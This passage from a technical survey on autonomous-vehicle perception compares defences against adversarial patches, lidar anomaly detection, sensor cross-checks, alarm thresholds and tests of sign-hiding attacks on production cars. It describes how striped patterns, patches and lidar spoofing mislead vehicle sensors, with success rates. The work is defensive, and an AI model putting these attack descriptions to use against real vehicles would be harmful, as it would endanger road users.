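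Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Randomisation resizes or pads the image or adds noise to it, and bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values. Adversarial training retrains the network on attacked images, in this case from a mix of four attacks. Diffusion repair uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean picture. In the table, a positive error means the car ahead seemed further away than it was. The first two error columns come from an attack that adjusts a patch on the car ahead frame by frame, and the third comes from mild random noise. The last column shows the share of stop signs that YOLOv8 found under the attack of Eykholt's group.

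| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Error at 60–80 m, noise only | Stop signs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 m | 6.8 m | 0.1 m | 83.8% |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.0 m | −1.9 m | 83.6% |
| Randomisation | 4.7 m | −21.4 m | −24.2 m | 81.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.2 m | 0.6 m | −2.6 m | 83.8% |
| Adversarial training | 4.9 m | 0.8 m | −43.0 m | 89.0% |
| Diffusion repair | 8.4 m | −4.1 m | −5.3 m | 90.0% |

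Without a defence, a car 15 metres ahead could appear about 45 metres away, which is the most dangerous kind of error in the table. Blurring and rounding hardly help at that range. Randomisation helps a lot, but it makes distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer even without an attack, which could cause needless braking. A distant car covers few pixels, so resizing and noise easily destroy the detail the network needs.

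Adversarial training looks like the best compromise apart from its error of −43 metres. Chen and colleagues think the training improved short-range estimates at the expense of long-range ones. But the same network was off by less than two metres at that range under all three stronger attacks, so someone should repeat the measurement before relying on it. The errors are also averages of positive and negative values, which can cancel out and make a defence look more accurate than it is.

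The choice of training attacks also matters. When Chen's group trained YOLOv8 only on the sign attack from Eykholt's study, its mean average precision against a simple gradient attack fell from 72.7 without any defence to 40.8. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered versions of an image similarly, gave only modest improvements. The group report no attacks adapted to the defences, so the table covers only existing attacks, and an attacker who knew the defence might do better.

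### Choosing a defence

The options differ most in how long they take and in what they assume about the attack.

| Option | Added work while driving | Cost on clean images | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blurring | About 20 ms | Small distance errors | The attack relies on fine detail |
| Adversarial training | None | Possible errors at long range | The attack resembles those in training |
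| Grey out influential pixels | About 85 ms | None found in 50 images | The patch has the most influence |
| SpaNN | Grows with the number of thresholds | False alarms | The patch causes dense, strong activations |
| Growing regions | About 1.5 s | None found in 100 images | Part of the object is recognisable without the patch |
| Diffusion repair | 1–2 s | Distances too short | The generator can remove the pattern |
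| PatchCleanser on signs | At least 36 runs | Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.7% | One square patch, up to 2.4% of the image |

For a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second, adversarial training on a mix of attacks is a sensible first step, followed by a separate check of long-range accuracy. SpaNN or a similar detector can run beside the main network, since it doesn't change that network's output. Using 10 thresholds instead of 20 cuts SpaNN's added computation by about half with little loss of accuracy. Double masking is best suited to traffic signs, because the crops are small and a sign stays in view for many frames, so the software doesn't need to classify it in every one. The slow methods are still useful for searching a fleet's recordings for attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

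Whichever option a team chooses, it should attack the complete system, including the defence, and report how much the attacker had to give up. The team should then print and test the best patches, because most results in this field come from digital patches.

### Attacks outside these assumptions

A wrap like the one on the Toyota Yaris covers nearly the whole car, so masking it would also remove the car, and region growing has no unaltered part to start from. Adversarial training could include wraps, but none of these studies tested that. These defences work on camera images, whereas the rooftop objects from Tu's group deceive lidar through their shape.

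Signs with readable instructions, like those in the CHAI experiments, can mislead a model without having unusual textures or causing unusual activations. A defence that masked these signs would also mask a road worker's sign.

This conflict affects every defence that stops small regions from changing a decision. A certified label is one that no small region can change, which helps when the region is a sticker. But the digits on a speed-limit sign also occupy a small region, as does a pallet 60 metres ahead. If a team applied double masking directly to the braking decision, a mask could hide the pallet, and the defence might treat it as a patch. Masking is therefore safer for recovering the label of a known object than for filtering the whole scene, and the detector for unknown objects should receive the original image.

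## Cross-checking sensors, setting the alarm and choosing the vehicle's response

When a camera network labels a wooden pallet as road, lidar can still show that something rises about 14 centimetres from the surface. A car doesn't have to identify an object to avoid hitting it, so measuring occupied space is a useful check on the camera. The same check works for lost cargo and for a pedestrian that a patch hides from the network. But it also raises false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for all of them creates a new danger. Engineers must therefore decide how much evidence each response requires.

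### Measuring occupied space

Lidar gives the distance to whatever reflected the laser pulse. A simple check on the camera has four steps:

1. The software estimates the height of the road surface from the lidar points.
2. It groups neighbouring points that lie more than a set height above that surface, such as 10 centimetres.
3. It keeps the groups that lie in the car's planned path.
4. If the camera network reports only road at the same place, the software raises an alarm.

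A height limit of 10 centimetres keeps the pallet but discards a plank 5 centimetres thick. A limit low enough to keep the plank also flags speed bumps and errors in the estimated surface. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) warns that ground-removal methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many small objects.

Radar and stereo cameras can provide the same kind of evidence. In tests of the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, the strongest digital attack that Chen and colleagues tried made cars within 20 metres appear 34 metres further away on average. A radar reading of 15 metres would reveal an error that large.

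How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera misses 5% of obstacles and lidar misses 10%. If the misses are independent and either sensor can raise the alarm, the car misses 0.5% of obstacles but gets the false alarms of both sensors. If both sensors have to agree, most false alarms disappear, but the car catches 85.5% of obstacles. But misses are rarely independent. If 2% of obstacles are so flat that neither sensor can detect them, the car will miss at least 2% under either rule.

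### Anomaly datasets for lidar

A neural network can also process the lidar points, but it is again limited to a closed list of labels. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network labelling an armchair as road, although the chair's points clearly stand above the road surface. Researchers have therefore developed anomaly scores for lidar too.

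The main public test is STU, a dataset that Nekrasov's group recorded with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. It has 70 sequences with unfamiliar objects, such as a chair, a bucket and a computer monitor. In two sequences, the group came across the objects on public roads. For the others, a team placed objects on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to warn of approaching vehicles. The labels extend to 150 metres, but the scores count only points within 50 metres because the older dataset used for most of the training has no labels beyond that.

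A typical object in STU returns fewer than 50 of the roughly 100,000 laser points in a scan. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among the 193.9 million in the validation set, or about one in 2,200. The table shows how quickly results have improved. It uses the same metrics as for cameras, AP (higher is better) and FPR95 (lower is better).

| Method | Test data | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
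| Three networks compared (2025) | STU, hidden test set | 5.2 | 58.1% |
| NDP (April 2026) | STU, hidden test set | 61.3 | 3.3% |
| NDP (April 2026) | STU, validation set | 74.2 | 1.4% |
| LIDO (April 2026) | STU, validation set | 27.5 | 34.9% |
| RGDB (November 2026) | STU, validation set | 90.0 | 0.08% |
| LIDO (April 2026) | DriveOSS, test set | 4.4 | 32.7% |

NDP, the method from Li's group, owes much of its gain to artificial obstacles. During training, the software picks a patch of road and raises some of its points in a smooth random pattern, creating lumps of many shapes. Training with these lumps as the only stand-ins for real obstacles gave an AP of 67.1 on the validation set. Using the unlabelled parts of real scans instead, mostly things like bins, lamps and parking meters, gave only 2.1. Artificial lumps seem to work better because they don't teach the network to recognise a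 few particular objects.

*Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best validation result with RGDB, which has two branches. One learns to tell artificial obstacles from familiar classes. The other rebuilds the network's internal features from patterns typical of normal scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. When the branches were trained separately, the first completely missed 678 objects, counting an object once per scan. The reconstruction branch found at least part of 249 of these and missed the other 429.

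RGDB also uses up to four earlier scans, while the other methods in the table use one. Adding the earlier scans raised the AP of the reconstruction branch from 76.1 to 83.6. This is good evidence that temporal information helps, but the extra scans also make the comparison with NDP uneven.

With the point counts from *ReinSeg*, even an FPR95 of 0.08% means about 79 falsely flagged points per scan, compared with 42 correctly flagged ones, so the rest of the system still has to remove false points. Grouping points into objects removes many of them. After grouping, RGDB correctly outlined 1,531 objects and reported 331 that did not match a real one, but it missed or poorly outlined about a third of the real objects.

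Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, criticise STU for its simple scenes and few anomalies. Results on a newer dataset support their concern. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 lidar frames in clear and cloudy weather, at night, and in rain and snow. The lowest FPR95 in their comparison was 32.7%, from LIDO, which Mosco's group developed. Another method had a higher AP, 12.6, but it flagged every normal point at the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous ones. The comparison does not include NDP or RGDB, so we can't assume that their STU results would hold in snow.

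Adding camera images raised one network's accuracy on familiar classes from 35% to 48% in scenes without anomalies, but lowered its average precision for anomalies with all five scoring methods. With the best method, it fell from 12.6 to 5.8. A network that combines sensors can learn to rely on the camera and repeat its errors. If the lidar is meant to check the camera, a separate program that uses only lidar is safer.

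### Consistency between frames

A real object can't appear from nowhere or jump several metres in a tenth of a second, so checking whether detections are consistent over time is useful against lidar spoofing, in which an attacker sends false laser returns to the sensor. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) considers an attacker who can add up to 200 false points and create a "ghost" vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead, close enough to cause emergency braking.

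*ADoPT* (2023) looks for such ghosts among the points themselves. It predicts the current scan from earlier ones, overlays the prediction on the actual scan and groups nearby points into clusters. It then removes every cluster that includes a predicted point. Any cluster left over has no counterpart in the earlier scans and may be fake.

*Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, by Cho and colleagues, reports in its supplement that ADoPT found 97.2% of fake cars made of densely packed points. Other attacks were harder to catch without false alarms. With settings chosen for dense points, ADoPT caught 95.2% of fake pedestrians and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean frames. For sparse points, the best settings caught 85.4% and wrongly flagged 9.3%. At 10 scans a second, a 4.5% rate would mean 27 false alarms a minute, so the check alone can't determine which objects the planner should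 ignore.

The check mainly fails when a fake object is next to a real vehicle, because the software merges the two. Cho's group consider this fairly harmless, since the car must avoid the real vehicle anyway. A more serious limit is that ADoPT covers objects an attacker adds in a single frame, not real objects an attacker removes from the scan. Catching removals would require looking for objects that suddenly vanish from a place the sensor can still measure.

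A child who runs out from behind a van also does not appear in earlier scans, so software should not delete an object just because it is new. It can start braking and use the next few scans, or another sensor, to decide whether to keep braking.

### Objects that several sensors miss

Adding sensors helps least with very thin or flat objects. Lidar has gaps between its beams. If 128 beams cover 45 degrees vertically, neighbouring beams are about 18 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres. A taut chain two centimetres thick can hang between two of them, and cameras are also poor at detecting objects this thin. A flat sheet of metal is difficult to detect because it rises so little above the road. Radar detects metal well but usually measures height poorly, so it can register a harmless plate on the road as an obstacle.

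An attacker can also aim at the sensor used for checking, as with the rooftop object that hid a car from lidar. The sensors in a stereo camera are especially easy to deceive together because both record the same pattern. Stereo software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance is

Z = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras in metres, and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose f is 2,144 pixels, B is 0.3 metres and the object is 20 metres away. The correct shift is about 32 pixels. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 22 or 42 pixels matches almost as well. The software may then report 29 or 15 metres.

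The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test of this weakness. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it measured part of the vehicle as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and ordinary repeated patterns such as fences can cause the error without an attacker. The university does not report how large or frequent the errors were, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how likely it is to work.

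Rampazzi's team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong depth. For AI models, they changed the models themselves instead of only adding more striped images to the training data. A planner should treat a striped area with no reliable depth as unknown, because treating it as empty could cause a collision.

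Other attacks make a near object seem far away, which is more dangerous than unneeded braking. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures worked poorly when printed but much better when separated by regular gaps. These striped patches also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that makes the object it covers blend into the background in the stereo depth map. In tests with a full driving system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty paths.

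A fault in just one of a stereo pair's two cameras can produce a false distance. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched only one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The scratch produced a streak of light, and the camera placed a surface 21 metres away at about 2 metres. Lidar or radar would be a better check here than a third camera of the same kind.

### How often an alarm is right

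Because dangerous anomalies are rare, even a detector with few errors can produce mostly false alarms. A hypothetical detector that processes 10 frames a second and raises one false alarm in every 10,000 frames would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. That adds up to 72 in the 20 hours it takes to drive 1,000 kilometres at 50 km/h.

Suppose the car also meets one real anomaly in those 1,000 kilometres, and the detector catches 95% of real anomalies. The share of alarms that are real is then

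0.95 / (0.95 + 72) = 1.3%.

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise this figure to about 12%, while raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change it. To make alarms more trustworthy, engineers should therefore usually reduce false alarms first, without letting the detection rate fall.

One common method is to wait until the detector has flagged the same place in three consecutive frames. This adds 0.2 seconds after the first detection, during which the car travels 2.8 metres. Some false alarms will still get through, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next, and a poster may cause false detections for as long as it is in view. If a tenth of the false alarms persisted, about seven would remain in 1,000 kilometres. No real system will come close to the rate expected if errors in successive frames were independent,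 when the chance of three in a row would be one in a trillion and a car could drive more than a billion kilometres between false alarms.

The rule can also delay real alarms. If a detector catches a pallet in 95% of frames, independently each time, it has an 86% chance of catching it in all of the first three. Accepting detections in any three of the first five frames raises the chance to 99.9%, though the decision may take 0.4 seconds. The software also has to allow for the car's movement when checking whether two detections are in the same place.

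The best way to choose these settings is to run the detector on long recordings of ordinary driving and count separate alarms per hour rather than flagged pixels. One shadow may trigger false detections in 20 frames but cause only one unnecessary braking.

### The 2018 Uber crash

Waiting for certainty contributed to the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car. On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

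The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, and she was more than 100 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an other object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software was also not designed to expect a pedestrian outside a crossing.

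The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. When that second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the system sounded a warning and slowed the car only gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Full braking 1.2 seconds before the impact could have reduced the speed to roughly 15 mph, by a simple calculation that ignores the time brakes take to engage.

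The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was in control. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay.

An anomaly detector should keep an object's track when its label changes. If something has moved sideways towards the lane for three seconds, its path matters more than whether the network classifies it as a bicycle. Any delay to filter out false alarms should also have a limit based on the time left before a collision. Waiting 0.2 seconds is reasonable when an object is 80 metres away, but waiting one second when it is 20 metres away may leave no time to brake.

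### Matching the response to the evidence

False alarms cause harm when a car reacts too strongly. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 vehicles because a software error could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, often at highway speeds. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking. Motorcyclists had earlier run into the back of two Zoox test cars that braked suddenly.

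The regulator's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking therefore requires tests for both kinds of error. A car has to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, but it must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when driving between two parked cars. A team can test for anomalies the same way, by pairing each obstacle with a harmless object that produces similar sensor readings.

How certain an alarm has to be depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, B the harm that the response prevents if it is real, and C the harm that the response causes if it is false. The response is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

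p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that slowing gently prevents 500 units of harm when an object is real and causes 1 unit when it is not. Slowing gently is worthwhile if p is above 0.2%. If hard braking prevents 1,000 units but causes 100 when the alarm is false, it is worthwhile only if p is above 9%. The hypothetical alarm above, which is right 1.3% of the time, would justify slowing gently but not hard braking. If persistence or a lidar check raised p to 12%, hard braking would also be justified.

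| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Remaining risk if the object is real |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down gently | Lost time and a small risk from behind | The car may still hit the object, at a lower speed |
| Steer round it | Possible collision with other traffic | The next lane may not be clear |
| Brake hard to a stop | A vehicle behind may hit the car | The car may stop too late, or block the lane |
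| Ask a remote operator | A delay and the operator's time | The car may reach the object before the answer arrives |

Gentle slowing is the best response to weak evidence because it gives the sensors more time and still lets the car choose another response. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 14 metres to 5. But the car still has to choose the right action next. A Waymo taxi slowed for floodwater but then drove on.

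Swerving requires stronger evidence than slowing down, both that the object is dangerous and that the space beside it is free. In the AAA Foundation's crash data, crashes that followed an attempt to avoid debris were much deadlier than those in which a vehicle hit the debris. A car can often drive over a plastic bag or straddle a small object, so the planner needs an estimate of the object's height and stiffness as well as an anomaly score. If the sensors can't provide that estimate, slowing early is usually safer than swerving late.

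A remote operator can help decide whether a stationary car may drive round an object, but is little use in an emergency because the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer. The car should therefore slow down or stop first. False alarms also add up across a fleet. At 3.6 an hour per car, 1,000 cars would send 3,600 requests an hour. If each took 30 seconds, answering them would keep 30 operators working without a break.

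The harm from a false alarm depends on the traffic. Hard braking does little harm on an empty street but may cause a crash on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The planner can therefore use rear-facing sensors to adjust the threshold, though avoiding a real pedestrian ahead should still take priority over avoiding a possible collision from behind.

### Emergency braking against patch attacks

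Most studies of patches examine only the perception error. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the rest of the car could prevent a crash. They tested OpenPilot, which follows the car ahead and keeps to its lane while a human driver remains responsible. They connected it to a driving simulator, where it drove at 50 mph toward slower traffic.

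The group fed errors of the size found in earlier studies directly into OpenPilot's outputs, without printing or rendering any patches. One attack made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away, another changed the steering, and a third did both. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react. Every attack caused an accident when nothing intervened, so the table shows the share of those accidents that each protection prevented. The "command check" blocks acceleration and braking outside set limits.

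| Protection | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with the false distance | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, command check and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Learned backup controller | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

The first two rows differ because emergency braking estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. At 50 mph, the simulated system began to brake when this time fell below 5.9 seconds and braked fully below 2.3. If the car ahead is 19 metres away and travelling at 30 mph, the true time is 2.1 seconds and the system should brake fully. But if the camera network overestimates the distance by 38 metres, the calculated time is 6.4 seconds and the system does nothing.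 Emergency braking therefore offers little protection when it takes its distance from the deceived camera network.

Independent braking was much less effective against the steering attack, because a car can leave its lane without approaching anything ahead. A fast driver helped more, preventing 77.5% of these accidents alone with a reaction time of one second, compared with 40% at 3.5 seconds. When friction was reduced by 75%, as on ice, a combination of driver, command check and braking based on the false distance prevented only 18% of steering accidents, down from 47% on a dry road.

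The backup controller was a small neural network that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. It received correct sensor data and prevented nearly all forward collisions in the distance attack, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs. A backup system therefore needs testing for the accidents it may cause as well as those it prevents.

Adding protections could also make the result worse. When both attacks happened at once, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver, command check and independent braking together prevented 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver when steering was the better response.

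These results come only from simulation and assume that every attack deceives the network. Even without an attack, OpenPilot hit the car ahead in 10 of 20 runs when that car braked suddenly to a stop. The exact percentages may not apply to a real vehicle, but the advantage of an independent distance sensor is large and has a clear cause. A manufacturer should also test whether drivers can still steer while emergency braking is active.

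## Testing the whole system and judging when it is safe enough

A car may still respond correctly to a stop sign that its network misses in half the camera frames of an approach, because the detections in the other half are enough. For the same reason, a false sign reported in only a few frames can have a lasting effect. Error rates for single images therefore poorly predict how often a vehicle will do the wrong thing, and the only way to find out is to test the vehicle.

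### Published attacks on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide road signs from cars on general sale. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they do not identify the four, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, giving five pairings of car and sign type.

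Wang's group chose three hiding attacks, RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE, which had already worked on models other than the ones they were designed for. None had public code, so the group rebuilt all three. They optimised each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which served as surrogate models, or stand-ins, for the cars' unknown software. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings make 30 combinations.

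The group ran the tests on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They drove each car past each printed sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver would need it, either before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed-limit sign. Without an attack, the cars displayed the right sign every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, both hiding the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every attacked speed-limit sign. The success rates in the original papers would not have predicted this. RP2 had a success rate of only 18.9% in its own paper, yet one version of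 it fooled this car in every run. FTE had a success rate of 89.8%, and its developers had also used it to fool a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

### Spatial memorisation

Part of the explanation is that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, which Wang's group call spatial memorisation. The group parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

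An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign if it detects it even once, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of ten stretches of road, and an attack has a 90% chance of working on each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of making a false sign appear at least once is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or almost 100%.

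Wang's group use the same reasoning in their own metrics, but let the success rate vary with distance and calculate the number of stretches:

hiding = Π over i of fᵢ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − Π over i of (1 − gᵢ)^(m/n)

m = d / (v × t)

Here n is the number of distance bands in which the attack was measured. In band i, fᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack hides the sign, and gᵢ is the share in which it makes a false sign appear. The number of stretches, m, depends on the distance d at which the model normally detects the sign, the car's speed v, and the shortest time t the car needs to memorise a sign. The simple example sets every fᵢ and gᵢ to 0.9 and m to 10.

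The result depends heavily on t, which only the manufacturers know. The experiment showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, with a detection distance of 30 metres and 90% success throughout, the hiding rate would be 79% for a t of one second and 1% for a t of a twentieth of a second. The group therefore averaged its results over that range of times and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The researchers then applied the metrics to printed signs they had filmed outdoors. The last two columns of the table cover attacks on a research detector whose weights the attacker knows.

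| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within five metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car with this kind of memory would almost certainly have stored the sign. SIB's appearing version looked weaker than its hiding version when averaged over frames, but when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, almost twice as often as the hiding version.

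The formulas still treat the stretches as independent, but the same print in the same light will tend to work, or fail, for a whole approach. If the result never changed during an approach, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign in 90% of approaches, not the 35% the formulas give. The metrics therefore probably understate how often hiding attacks succeed and overstate how often appearing attacks do.

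Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the cars. The one car that showed no such memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that the attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer between models probably explains many of the other failed attacks.

A car must detect a pedestrian or a pallet while it still has room to brake. An attack that hides one only has to work until the car reaches its stopping distance, so hiding an obstacle may be easier than hiding a sign.

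### How far the result goes

With only three runs, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, by the usual 95% bound, so the 28 failures together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. The group estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but it reaches this figure by counting all sales of all five candidate brands, as if every model from a brand used the same software.

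The low speed probably favoured the cars. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more time to detect the sign. All the tests were in bright sunshine, and no attack was adapted to the car being tested. The tests measured whether a symbol appeared on the dashboard, and a driver who sees the real sign can ignore a missing symbol.

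The group tested only hiding attacks on the cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) later tested attacks that make cars detect false signs. Production cars drove past adversarial signs ten times in each scenario, and in 97% of runs they displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. This result agrees with the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones.

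In other tasks, too, the rest of the vehicle may not compensate for a perception error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack that made over 70% of detections fail without affecting a complete driving system. It also cites patches on the road surface that made a car leave its lane before a driver could react. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on planners that turn camera images directly into a path, which leaves fewer stages where other software could correct an error. A patch designed to work in many scenes raised the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner, DiffusionDrive, but affected another planner much less. A manufacturer therefore has to test each combination of model, vehicle and task.

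### A test procedure

Testing should start with anomalies that nobody has used to train the detector or choose its threshold. Willers and colleagues warn that frames from one recording resemble each other, as do recordings from one place, so the team should split its data by object and location, not by frame. They also warn that developers who keep returning to a test set end up tuning the system to it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on 100 objects, each version has a true detection rate of 90% on such objects, and their errors are unrelated. The best version will typically score about 95% by luck. The team can avoid this by keeping a separate set of objects, using it only for release decisions and replacing it after a few uses.

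The team should report results for these objects separately from ordinary driving results. A test set with a pallet in every tenth scene can show what share of pallets the car detects, but not how many it will miss per thousand kilometres, because real roads have far fewer pallets. The team needs recordings of ordinary driving to measure the rate of false alarms.

The next step is physical trials. Each approach covers every distance, so the conditions to vary are the object's position, the light and the speed. Three positions, three kinds of light and two speeds make 18 conditions, and ten runs of each make 180 approaches. Wang's group needed over two hours for 42 runs with one car, so 180 would take about nine hours, during which the light changes a great deal. Alternating between attacked and clean objects and recording the brightness at each run lets testers separate the effect of the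 pattern from that of the sun.

Each condition needs a control run without the anomaly. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which tested patterns around the edges of traffic signs, first checked that the models classified the unaltered signs correctly from the same positions. However, the signs were printed on A4 paper, and some were photographed from half a metre away. At that distance, a sheet fills about as much of the picture as a 60-centimetre sign does at 1.4 metres, which is far too close to matter to a moving car, so prints should be full size. If the car stores the signs it detects, testers also have to clear that memory between runs, or one detection could decide several results.

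The trials should also include adaptive attacks that account for spatial memorisation. A hiding pattern that works moderately well at every distance is more dangerous to a car that remembers signs than one that works perfectly except between 15 and 20 metres. A test team that optimises only an attack's average success over distances will therefore underestimate the threat.

Tests that could injure someone on a road can be run in simulation instead. For this reason, *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used the simulator CARLA to test whether pedestrians in adversarial T-shirts could make a car change its motion and stop. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions determined what its sensors recorded next. An open-loop test replays a recording, so a car that brakes too late receives the same next image as one that brakes in time.

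*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a library of 70 closed-loop test items in CARLA, drawn from standards and vehicle-safety test programmes. A team can add bad weather, sensor noise or attacks to each. The published experiments use eight items, with ten variants of each. On average, a simulated patch lowered the average precision of a YOLOv5 car detector from 0.895 to 0.723. The effect ranged from none in right turns to a drop from 0.839 to 0.381 in a test with an oncoming vehicle.

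The group also ran four driving systems through the eight tests but reported those scores only for standard conditions, so the results do not show whether losing detections to the patch would have caused a collision. To find out, a team using the library should run the same scenario with and without the attack and compare what the car does.

The scores also show how an average can mislead. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor,

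P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. One collision with a pedestrian thus halves the score. LMDrive, which uses a vision-language model, had the highest average and no infractions. But when a pedestrian suddenly crossed, it completed only 2% of the route and scored 2. TransFuser completed 67% of the same route with a penalty factor of 0.5, the same as for hitting one pedestrian, and scored 33.5. A score that rewards progress can rank a run with a serious infraction far above one in which the car barely moved.

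Results are more useful when they describe how the car drove. For each kind of anomaly, a report can give the number of encounters, how often the car stopped or steered clear in time, the smallest remaining gap, and how often the car braked for nothing. This also avoids penalising harmless errors. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Under the usual detection measures, this counts the same as failing to detect one directly in front of the car.

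### What test mileage can prove

Suppose that a car misses dangerous objects at an average rate of r per kilometre, independently of each other. The chance of no miss in n kilometres is then e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a test of n kilometres without a miss gives a 95% upper bound of

r ≤ 3 / n.

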